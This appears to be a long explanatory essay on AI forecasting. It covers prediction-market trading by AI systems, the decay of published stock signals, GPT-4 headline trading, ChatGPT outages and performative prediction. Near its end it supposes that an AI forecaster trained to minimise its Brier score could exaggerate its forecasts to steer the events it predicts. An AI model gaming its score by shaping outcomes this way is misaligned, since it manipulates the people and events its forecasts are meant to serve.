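According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, a heavily traded subject, and the AI only matched the market. Its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

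### What founders say they have earned

The most striking profit figures come from the people who run AI forecasting companies. At a prediction market conference in 2026, one founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said that an AI was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio whose returns did not depend on whether the market rose or fell, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed both but acknowledged that the stock-market result could be luck. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to say so at a conference.

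Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months means doubling the money about every two weeks. Another seven months at that rate would give more than $100 billion. The founder did not expect the growth to continue like that, and told Alexander that Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, that the AI had already taken it, and that people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

This account fits how small markets work, where a few thousand dollars might be enough to correct a mispriced contract. If a trader puts $3,000 into each contract at an average profit of 10%, making $2 million takes about 6,700 contracts, or about 220 a week for seven months. Few people could research that many questions, but an AI can. The founder's edge may therefore have come more from checking hundreds of small markets that skilled people had not bothered with than from better judgement.

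### Tests in which AI models trade

Published trading tests have gone much worse. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human help. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%, and the models that did more research did no better.

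Trading costs may explain much of this. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents and traders offer to buy it at 48 and sell it at 52. A model whose forecasts are exactly as good as the market's pays 52 cents plus Kalshi's fee of about 1.75 cents, so it loses about 7% of its stake on average. If it stakes its whole account on such contracts three times, it loses about 20% of the account on average. The six models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi in total.

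The six models also traded real money on Polymarket for the last four weeks of the test and lost only 1.1% on average. Five of them made 481 trades in total, and the sixth made none. They could choose from every market on Polymarket but were limited to a fixed list of 29 contract types on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models chose well on Polymarket or found better prices there. All six models are now about a year old, and they did not have the research routines that companies such as Cassi use.

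Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, show how much a trader's returns depend on how they size their bets on a forecast. They took 58 bets that an AI system had favoured on Polymarket and replayed them under different staking rules. Staking $10 on each bet lost 10.7%. Dividing the same total in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the market price lost 55.5%, because the system was most wrong where it disagreed most with the market. Benter's racing model had the same weakness, which he corrected for by blending its probabilities with the public's.

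The best rule made 15.9%. It rejected bets when the data was out of date, the model lacked confidence or too few people were trading. It then took the bets that offered the highest expected return per month, since a 20% return in ten days is worth more than 20% in a year. To set the stake, it started from the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of a bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run if the forecast is right. For a contract that costs q and a forecast of p, this share is

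(p − q)/(1 − q).

If a contract costs 50 cents and the forecast is 60%, the Kelly criterion gives a stake of 20% of the bettor's money. The bettor stakes only a quarter of that, or 5%, because the forecast may be wrong.

This is slim evidence that staking rules can make a weak forecaster profitable. The profit was $131 on 42 bets, which luck could easily produce, and some of the bets had not been settled. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329 on settled questions, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But the losses under the other rules show that an investor can do badly by betting most where an AI system disagrees most with the price.

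Wang and colleagues also describe two larger tests with similar results. In one, leading models matched the market's accuracy but didn't break even. In the other, most models lost money once the test accounted for the prices at which they could have traded.

Election forecasts show the same difference between busy and neglected markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what traders would have earned on Kalshi if they had trusted public statistical models, such as those of FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*, over the market price. They would have lost 92 to 100 cents per dollar staked in the national presidential race and 50 to 83 cents in the battleground states. These losses are closer to one bad result than to many, because the same candidate won nearly all of these races. No model made a profit on Kalshi's presidential contracts,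 which drew more than $200 million. The models clearly succeeded only on contracts for individual House districts, which were six days old and had attracted less than a thousandth of the money on Kalshi's election contracts.

### Who wins and who pays

Apart from fees, one trader's profit on a prediction market is another's loss. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

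The winners tended to post limit orders, which name a price and wait for somebody to accept it, while the losers tended to use market orders, which accept the best price on offer. In the example above, whoever buys with a market order pays 52 cents for something worth 50, and the trader who posted the offer gains the difference. A program can earn this way without forecasting better than other professionals. It has to notice quickly when its offers are out of date, because otherwise someone with fresher news will accept them, but software can watch for this around the clock.

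Many of the biggest winners appear to be professionals who placed thousands or even millions of automated bets, according to FlowingData's (2026) summary of a *Washington Post* analysis. Others probably had inside knowledge. The trading record can show that a program placed an order, but not whether a language model supplied the probability, so the share of these profits that AI forecasters earned is unknown.

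The exchanges have reasons to welcome such traders. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, reports that Kalshi actively recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds to post offers. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* reports that Polymarket does not ban consistent winners, and that the venue becomes more profitable for systematic traders as the number of ordinary customers grows.

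Professionals' profits on prediction markets come from ordinary users' losses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) says that professionals capture most of the gains. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections lost money.

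In Kyle's model, uninformed traders lose less when more informed traders compete. If AI forecasters were already competing hard, ordinary users should get better prices than bookmakers offer. That does not seem to have happened yet. The *Washington Post* analysis found that Polymarket users lose at roughly the same rate as online customers of traditional bookmakers, and the Roosevelt Institute thinks that ordinary users of prediction markets often lose more. But prediction market users and bookmakers' customers may choose different kinds of bet, and neither comparison isolates the effect of AI.

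A profitable AI forecaster may also reveal its forecasts by trading on them. Anyone can follow a successful account's trades in Polymarket's records, and *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) studies the practice of copying them. Copying helps the original trader only if the copiers buy after that trader has finished buying.

### How much better can forecasts get?

AI forecasters that matched the best human forecasters would still be faster and cheaper. How much better than people they could become depends on how predictable the world is, and informed people disagree about this.

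In a passage that Alexander quotes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to surpass people by a wide margin in relatively few real-world mental tasks. They think forecasting has a lot of irreducible error and that people are already near the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

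Daniel Reeves reaches a similar conclusion about forecasting in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. *Prediction Without Markets*, which Reeves co-wrote, found that markets were only slightly more accurate than simple models. Reeves thinks that most forecasts are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, so AI may become slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years, but not much better. Reeves disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about what this implies, and expects AI to become far better than people at most other things.

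Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* and gave about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than the best people. The main argument is that sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Alexander estimates that skilled forecasters improve on guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points in sport but by 0.13 points on Metaculus, where most questions concern world events.

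That comparison reflects differences between the questions more than the remaining room for improvement. Some questions about world events have obvious answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and anyone can beat a 50% guess on those. The 2010 research also looked separately at football games between strong and weak teams, which should be easier to predict. The market's typical error on those games was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a simple model based on past wins.

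To estimate the limit, Alexander compared forecasting with earlier advances, such as the progress of chess computers since they first beat the human champion in 1997. By these estimates, if the market gives an event a 50% chance and the event later happens, an AI at the limit would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. Alexander calls the calculations rough, and they depend on forecasting improving as much as these other fields did.

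Even the lowest figure would be worth a lot to a trader. Suppose half of the contracts priced at 50 cents really have a 64% chance of paying out and half have a 36% chance, and an AI can tell which is which. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or 54%. The average is this low because the AI correctly gave many of those events only a 36% chance. But the AI can expect to gain 14 cents per contract before fees by buying those worth 64 cents for 50 and betting against those worth 36.

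This edge would shrink quickly if other traders had the same AI. In Kyle's model, ten traders with the same forecast leave only one-eleventh of the gap between the price and the forecast, or 1.3 cents, which is less than Kalshi's fee of 1.75 cents.

If Kapoor, Narayanan and Reeves are right, a better model will add little to the price of a heavily traded contract, and the remaining profits will come from neglected markets, low costs and other traders' mistakes. If Alexander is right, each new generation of AI will forecast better than the market price, and whoever has it first will profit. The Metaculus results so far fit both views. The bots have almost caught up with the professionals in about a year, but only a clear lead over them would count against a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy.

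Ordinary AI users would probably gain little in either case. Alexander estimates that standard chatbots forecast about as well as the best specialised systems did nine to twelve months earlier. By the time the public can get forecasts of a given quality, the owners of the specialised systems will have been trading on equally good ones for most of a year.

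## Stock-market signals after publication and after ChatGPT

Finance professors publish stock-picking rules much as sports economists publish betting strategies. In a typical study, companies that ranked highest on some public measure, such as the previous year's share returns, later outperformed those that ranked lowest. As with betting on April underdogs, the returns from these rules can be compared before and after publication, but far more money is available to exploit them. Since late 2022, investors have also been able to use ChatGPT to turn company headlines into trading signals at almost no cost.

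### Ninety-seven published predictors

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors from 80 studies and built a portfolio from each. Most of these portfolios buy the fifth of stocks that the predictor ranks highest and sell short the fifth it ranks lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Such a portfolio earns the difference between the two groups' returns, so market-wide moves largely cancel out.

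As with published betting strategies, a stock-market predictor may earn less after publication because the original result was partly luck or because people are trading on it. McLean and Pontiff separated these explanations using the gap between the last month of a study's data and its journal publication, which averaged 56 months. Luck in the original result can't raise returns during this gap, because the data are new, and most investors haven't heard of the predictor yet.

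The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original samples. McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with its own earlier record and estimated that the return was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower in the gap and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. Before trading costs, someone with $1 million on each side of the portfolio would have made about $70,000 a year in the original period, $52,000 in the gap and $29,000 after publication.

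McLean and Pontiff could reject the explanations that the original return was entirely luck or entirely fair pay for taking a risk. A return due to luck would have vanished as soon as the sample ended, and publication would not have changed a return that was pay for risk, because investors who learn about a risk still want to be paid for it. They treat the 26% decline between the end of the sample and publication as the most that luck can explain, since some investors probably saw a draft of the paper and began trading before it was published. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the total decline for trading prompted by publication. The decline also held up when they allowed for a general trend over time.

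Their other evidence fits this explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks the predictors picked, and short selling rose in the low-ranked stocks relative to the high-ranked ones. A newly published predictor's returns started to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as they would if the same funds were trading all of them. Returns held up better where the chosen stocks were expensive to trade or had risks that were hard to hedge. Returns also fell further for predictors that had looked most profitable, but luck would produce that pattern too.

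On average, these stock signals kept about two-fifths of their original return over roughly 13 years after publication. Trading costs would have reduced that further.

### The same predictors abroad

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated the analysis with 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, returns were 38% lower after the original sample and 62% lower after publication, similar to McLean and Pontiff's results. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline after publication.

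The foreign markets provide a second test of whether the predictors were luck. Researchers found most of them in American data, and chance patterns in that data should not recur in other countries and later years. In the major foreign markets, after the original samples ended, the predictors still earned about two-thirds of their original American return. Jacobs and Müller concluded that most of the predictors reflect real mispricing, and that the decline in the United States came mainly from traders acting on them.

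Publication alone therefore doesn't correct a price. Jacobs and Müller think that barriers to investing across borders kept out investors who would have traded on the research, even though it was available abroad. They sometimes found a decline in major foreign markets too, but only when they restricted the comparison to large stocks or to predictors that had been about as profitable there as in the United States.

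Researchers still disagree about the share due to luck. Jacobs and Müller contrast their result with Linnainmaa and Roberts's study of 36 American predictors based on company accounts. Those predictors' risk-adjusted returns were about 60% lower outside the original sample, in both later and earlier years. Investors could not have traded on the papers before they were written, so the lower returns in the earlier years look like evidence of luck, unless the market worked differently then. Jacobs and Müller also cite an estimate by Chen and Zimmermann that luck's share is only 12%.

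### Trading on headlines that ChatGPT has read

The best-known test of a language model as a stock picker is Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), which they have since extended. They gathered 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, about two-thirds from press releases and the rest from news articles. They asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored the answers 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for "don't know".

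In December 2023, a headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up trying to buy its rival Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial tool for scoring news rated the headline positive for Humana. GPT-4 rated it negative, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance to sell at a high price in a takeover.

Most headlines came out while the market was closed. For these, the test portfolio bought the good-news stocks at the opening price, sold the bad-news stocks short, and closed both positions at the end of the day. Before costs, it gained an average of 0.34% a day and made money on 58% of days.

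By the time trading opened, however, most of the price movement had already happened. Between the previous close and the opening, good-news stocks rose by an average of 1.27% and bad-news stocks fell by 1.79%. GPT-4's scores matched the direction of this first move on 93% of days, but only someone who had the news early could have profited from it. The 0.34% came from the movement after the opening, which was about a tenth of the total by the end of the day.

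Investors compare strategies using the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. The headline portfolio's return typically varied by about 1.8 percentage points from day to day, so its daily ratio was about 0.19. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of 2.97. The American stock market's long-run ratio is well below 1.

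Such a strategy is expensive to run because it replaces almost its entire portfolio every day. If buying and later selling a position costs 0.10% of its value, the portfolio loses about 0.19% a day to costs, which is more than half of its gross gain. The Sharpe ratio falls to 1.29. At a round-trip cost of 0.20%, the strategy loses money. A trading firm with very low costs could have used the signal, but most individuals could not.

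About three-quarters of the profit came from betting against bad-news stocks, and the effect was much stronger in small companies. Prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results at once, but they kept drifting after headlines about dividends or about executives trading their own company's shares. One would expect this difference, since professionals watch earnings closely and have less reason to study an executive's sale of stock in a small company, whereas a cheap language model can read all of this news.

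### Why the headline profits fell

The strategy did worse in each successive period. The last column below gives a standard approximation of how precisely the ratio can be measured over a period of that length.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang see this decline as consistent with investors adopting language models and speeding up the response of prices to news through their trades. Their theory, like Kyle's model, predicts such a decline. They call the evidence suggestive and say other market changes could have contributed.

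The timing weakens the case that adoption caused the fall. More than half of the fall had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT launched on 30 November of that year. Some funds may have used an earlier model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released to developers in March 2022. But GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of only 1.66 in the same test, so early users had a much weaker signal than the one whose profits were falling.

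Luck could also explain part of the trend. The gap between the first and last periods is about twice its standard error, so some decline is likely, but no change from one period to the next is clearly distinguishable from chance. The first period has only about 64 trading days.

Outdated knowledge may also have reduced the profit. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so by 2024 it was judging headlines about products, rivals and executives that did not appear in that data. A model with more recent training data might have remained more profitable. Lopez-Lira and Tang also posted their paper in April 2023 with the exact instructions they gave the model, so some of the later decline may be the kind of publication effect that McLean and Pontiff measured.

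### Look-ahead bias

Tests of AI forecasts on past share prices can suffer from look-ahead bias, as did some early tests that asked models about events they had already read about in training. Suppose someone asks a current model whether a January 2020 headline about a video-meeting company is good for its shares. The model has read about the pandemic that followed and may know that the shares soared, so its answer will look like excellent judgement. A test built from thousands of such answers will show a profit that nobody could have made. Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the tester can't check whether it did.

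Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided the bias by using only headlines from after the model's training data ended. They also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time to check whether knowledge of later events had leaked into the training data. A leak should have helped GPT-4 most near the start of the period, but GPT-4 did better in the later part.

This method allows only a short test, because a new model has already read about almost all the history it could be tested on. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, partly got around this by using old models. They had twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025, each with a fixed knowledge cutoff, rate the outlook for about 7,000 American stocks. The ratings were associated with returns over the following month, even after controlling for how the market already valued each company. They were also associated with later changes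 in analysts' forecasts.

The link was stronger for companies that many analysts follow, the opposite of what neglect by investors would produce. Lehner and Lopez-Lira suggest that even attentive investors find it hard to combine remarks scattered across many documents. But twelve versions give only twelve starting dates, so a few unusual periods could affect the result substantially, and a statistical link with returns does not show that trading on it would be profitable after costs.

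Another approach is to test models as events happen. A benchmark by Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy, described in LeCompte's *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*, gives AI systems only the information available when a company announces its earnings. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, language models account for about 20% of the price moves that follow, compared with about 5% for the traditional measure, which is how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts. However, these moves happen within seconds, so an investor using a model might not have time to trade on them.

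Even a test free of look-ahead bias can describe a trade that nobody could have made. GPT-4 became available 18 months after its training data ended, so no investor could have used it to earn the ratios of 6.54 and 3.68. An investor who started on its release day would have had only the weaker results at the bottom of the table.

### Which investors gained

Funds don't report whether they use ChatGPT, so to find out whether those using it profited, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI and Asset Management*) inferred its use from funds' trades. They had ChatGPT assess companies from transcripts of the calls in which managers discuss results with analysts. Then, using each fund's quarterly holdings, they measured how well ordinary financial figures explained its trades. If adding ChatGPT's assessments improved the explanation by enough, they counted the fund as a user.

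The same method picked out only about 2% of funds before 2022, when almost none could have been using such a model, so false alarms appear rare. After correcting for them, Sheng and colleagues estimate that 21% of hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors) used generative AI in 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Surveys give higher figures because they count any use at work. *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds* (Pai, 2025) reports that 95% of fund managers in a trade body's research said they used it.

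A hedge fund at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned about 2% to 4% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than one at the 25th percentile. The estimated gain was 1.8% to 3.5% in an earlier version of the paper. Hedge funds' trades that agreed with ChatGPT's assessments returned an average of 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that disagreed. Other investment companies gained nothing significant from adopting AI, and neither did smaller, younger or less active hedge funds. Funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out gained the most.

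These results fit the theory that an edge requires something rivals lack. Any fund could buy the same model, but only some had the staff and data to use it well. The figures may overstate ChatGPT's contribution, though, because the early adopters were larger, more active funds that had already performed better than others. A fund's trades might also match ChatGPT's assessments because its analysts had listened to the same calls and reached the same conclusions, or because the fund used other text-analysis software.

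Evidence from an earlier wave of AI suggests that the gain may not last. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) studies hedge funds that had applied AI methods to investing since the early 2010s. These funds beat other hedge funds at first, but their lead shrank over time, even among the earliest adopters. Sheng and colleagues study only the first years after ChatGPT's release, so they may have measured the gain before a similar decline.

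### When ChatGPT stops working

ChatGPT sometimes goes down during trading hours for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Economists can therefore compare trading during these outages with trading at other times, which avoids much of the timing problem in the headline study.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts the fall at about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during an outage, and for those owned by institutions that trade frequently. Prices also moved less in response to trades and varied less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that informed trading fell when ChatGPT was down, and that over longer periods its use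 made share prices more informative.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies ordinary investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each stock's trading in every five minutes of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. During outages, ordinary investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. Trading also became cheaper, as the effective gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 4.4%, and volatility fell by 9%.

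Both papers found that prices moved less without ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a loss of informed trading, while He's paper attributes it to a loss of overreaction. Later price movements can distinguish the two explanations, because a price that moves on real information should stay where it is, while an overreaction should reverse. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall in the minutes after heavy selling by ordinary investors and recover over the following days. This pattern weakened or disappeared during outages.

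This weakly supports He's explanation. Most of the estimates for outages are barely distinguishable from chance, and heavy buying showed no comparable pattern. The papers also study different people, so both may be right. A professional may use ChatGPT to get through a hundred-page filing before a rival, while an amateur may become too confident after reading a fluent summary of yesterday's bad news. Researchers can't check this directly in either paper because they don't know what investors asked or what ChatGPT answered.

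*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* combines the two effects in a single model. As more investors use language models, their orders carry more information but also more of the same mistakes, so prices first improve with adoption and then get worse. The paper finds that prices adjusted to information more slowly during ChatGPT outages. After ChatGPT's launch, price efficiency improved more for companies whose trading depended more on it, but the gains peaked after about ten and a half months, in the autumn of 2023, and then shrank. This rise and fall fits the model, although many other things changed in the market over the same period.

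The same paper found that ordinary investors' trading profits improved relative to those of institutions. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a similar improvement, which almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages. One of its researchers said that the gap could widen again as institutions build better tools. Sheng and colleagues found that AI widened differences among professional funds. This is compatible with the other two findings, since a free chatbot may help an amateur catch up with the average professional while a hedge fund with its own AI staff pulls further ahead.

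### How fast signals might decay

Two papers from 2026 model a market in which many investors use AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, ask how long a trading signal survives. ("Alpha" is traders' word for a return above what the risk justifies.) Their formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the rate at which a signal fades without AI, and δ is the extra decay that AI traders cause. δ grows with the number of institutions using AI and with how similar their signals are. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. They assume that 70% of institutions use AI and that their signals have a similarity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, the half-life falls to 18 months, so AI traders cause more than two-thirds of the decay.

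A new signal with a half-life of 58 months would average about 45% of its starting value over 13 years, close to the 42% that McLean and Pontiff's predictors kept after publication. With a half-life of 18 months, it would average only 17%.

The 18-month figure, however, follows from assumed values of adoption and similarity, and nobody has observed it. The paper's empirical section consists of simulations tuned to resemble real filings, so its finding that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024 is also simulated. The similarity of AI signals is especially uncertain, since Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that six leading language models disagreed substantially and systematically when scoring the same headlines. The rate without AI is also doubtful, because Meng and Chen based it on McLean and Pontiff's evidence, which already includes the effect of people trading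 on published research.

The headline strategy's record is in the same range. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 3.68 in 2022 to 2.33 in 2023, a pace that would halve it in about 18 months. Both numbers are so uncertain that this match may be a coincidence.

### Better forecasts, less new information

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, asks what information prices contain once AI trading is common. An investor who visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders may move the share price in the right direction, and so may an investor who uses a powerful AI to find a pattern in published reports. But only the first adds a fact that wasn't already public.

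In Shimao's model, every investor has the same public record and a private clue of their own. The more an AI can work out from the public record, the less the clue changes the investor's forecast. In the simplest version, the size of an investor's trade for each unit of the clue is

β / (γv),

where β is how far the clue shifts the forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains, and γ is the investor's dislike of risk. A better AI lowers β, which makes the investor trade less on the clue. It also lowers v, which makes the investor surer and so willing to trade more. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the first effect is stronger.

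For example, suppose that after an investor reads the public record, their uncertainty about a company's sales has a variance of 1. The clue's error also has a variance of 1, and luck adds 1 to the variance of the payoff. Then β is 0.5 and v is 1.5, so with γ equal to 1 the investor trades 0.33 for each unit of the clue. If a better AI halves the variance of the investor's uncertainty about sales, β falls to 0.33 but v falls only to 1.33, because the AI can't remove the luck. The investor now trades 0.25, a quarter less. Without luck, β and v would fall by the same proportion and the investor would trade the same amount as before.

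The earlier theory suggested that private knowledge keeps its value when everybody shares the same AI forecast, because rivals don't have that knowledge. Shimao's result qualifies this, since private knowledge may add less when the shared forecast is better.

However, the price becomes more useful to anyone with weak forecasting tools. When investors with powerful AI trade on what they find in public reports, the price reflects some of their analysis, and people who couldn't have done that analysis themselves can learn from it. Investors who already have powerful AI learn little from this, and they learn less than before from other people's private information.

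Shimao studied these effects using calculations, a simulated market where neural networks learn to forecast and trade, and two smaller tests outside that market.

| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Prices convey private information about 16% less precisely after investors adopt better AI and retrain | Calculated from the model |
| Seeing the price helps weak forecasters 12.4% more and strong forecasters 6.8% less as adoption rises | Simulated market |
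| The benefit of upgrading to a better AI falls by 44.2% as adoption rises | Simulated market |
| Market data cut the error of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60% and that of a richer one by 0.14% | 58,807 real company results |
| A newer language model responds about 6% less to a private clue than an older one | Real models, invented clues |

The 44.2% is the drop in an investor's risk-adjusted gain from switching from the weak AI to the strong one, with the same price and private clue in both cases. The gain shrinks because competitors have already put much of the strong AI's analysis into the price. Upgrading still pays in the simulation, but whether it would in a real market depends on what it costs.

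The earnings test uses real data, but it supports only one step of the argument. Share prices and recent returns improve a simple statistical model about four times as much as they improve a richer one, which is what one would expect if prices contain analysis that the simple model can't do. The test doesn't show that AI adoption changed what prices contain, and both improvements are very small.

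In the test with language models, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous financial information on 50 cases, along with a made-up research estimate of the company's next earnings. When the models also had past share returns, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast less in response to the estimate. This fits the idea that better AI relies less on private clues, but the test involved no trading.

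In the calculations, investors who never upgrade worsen the loss of information. They retrain their old algorithms on prices that other people's AI has changed, and they too come to rely less on their private information.

Huang and You (2026) raise a related concern about mutual funds. If AI makes short-term information easier to process and quicker to profit from, fund managers have a reason to spend less time on a company's long-term prospects. Share prices may then reflect next quarter's earnings more accurately but earnings over the next decade less accurately. Because companies use their own share prices to guide investment, this could also change what they build.

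## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Bets on a baseball team don't affect whether it wins, so sports betting shows how prices adjust to a shared forecast but gives almost no evidence about forecasts that affect the event itself. People also ask AI systems what a house will sell for, which road will be quickest and who will win an election, and those answers may affect what happens.

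A forecast is performative when people act on it and so change the outcome it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if the outcome moves towards the forecast and self-defeating if the outcome moves away.

### Can a published forecast be right?

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 paper of that title. His example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

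This seemed to make accurate public forecasts impossible, since people would react to any forecast and make it wrong. Herbert Simon answered the objection in a 1954 paper on election predictions. Suppose a private poll puts a candidate at 52%, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% attracts another 0.2 points of support. If the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52.4%. If the pollster publishes 52.5%, the candidate gets 52.5%. If voters instead shift to the underdog at the same rate, the accurate forecast is about 51.7%.

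Simon proved that some published forecast will match the resulting vote if the vote responds to forecasts without jumps. On a graph of the resulting vote against the forecast, both running from 0% to 100%, an unbroken curve has to cross the line where the two are equal. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar conclusion in the same year for a market in which producers plan around a published price forecast.

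Even with this proof, the pollster has to know how people will react to a forecast, and more than one forecast may be accurate. If voters follow the crowd strongly enough, a candidate might get 55% after a forecast of 55% and 45% after a forecast of 45%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the pollster's choice between them would decide the election.

### What happens when a model learns from outcomes it has changed

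Forecasters rarely work out beforehand how people will react to a forecast. They publish it, see what happens and update the model, which computer scientists call retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

Suppose the outcome equals a + b × forecast, where a is the outcome if the forecast is zero and b is how much the outcome changes when the forecast rises by one. The forecaster uses each outcome as the next forecast. In the table, the first forecast is 10 and a is always 10.

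| b | Forecasts, round by round | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.4 | Climbs to 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.9 | Settles near 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | Swings for ever |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | Swings more and more widely |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | Runs away |

At the stable points, 20 and 6.7, the outcome equals the forecast, so retraining changes nothing. The stable point is a/(1 − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from it by b. With b at 0.5, seven rounds bring the forecast within 0.1 of 20. If b is 1 or more, or −1 or less, the distance never shrinks.

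Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the outcomes move when the model changes by one unit. The term γ measures how sharply the penalty for a wrong forecast curves around the best forecast, and β measures how abruptly the slope of that penalty can change. With squared error as the penalty, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

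Some reactions leave no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge whenever an app gives at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and otherwise all use it. A forecast of 60% empties the bridge and a forecast of 40% jams it, so the retrained app's forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% and are wrong every time. Simon's proof does not apply because the drivers' response jumps at 50%.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gets around this problem by no longer looking for a single stable model. It shows that methods that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model also achieve a form of stability, however outcomes respond to the forecasts. On the bridge, forecasts that move between just above and just below 50% would produce jams half the time, so no fixed forecast would have scored better in hindsight. Such forecasts would do little to help a driver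 decide whether to take the bridge today.

A stable forecast also doesn't always get the best score. Suppose an event's chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it produces a chance of exactly 75%, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% exaggerates, because it raises the chance to only 76.7%, but its expected score is better, at 0.1833. The exaggeration pushes the event closer to certainty, and near-certain events are easier to predict. Training an AI forecaster to minimize its Brier score on events that respond to its forecasts could therefore produce a system that steers those events.

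A forecast's accuracy does not show how much it affected the outcome. In the first row of the table, a forecast of 20 is perfectly accurate, but the outcome is 10 when the forecast is zero. Measuring b requires forecasts that change for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and the best studies of houses, elections and traffic all find or create such changes.

### House-price estimates

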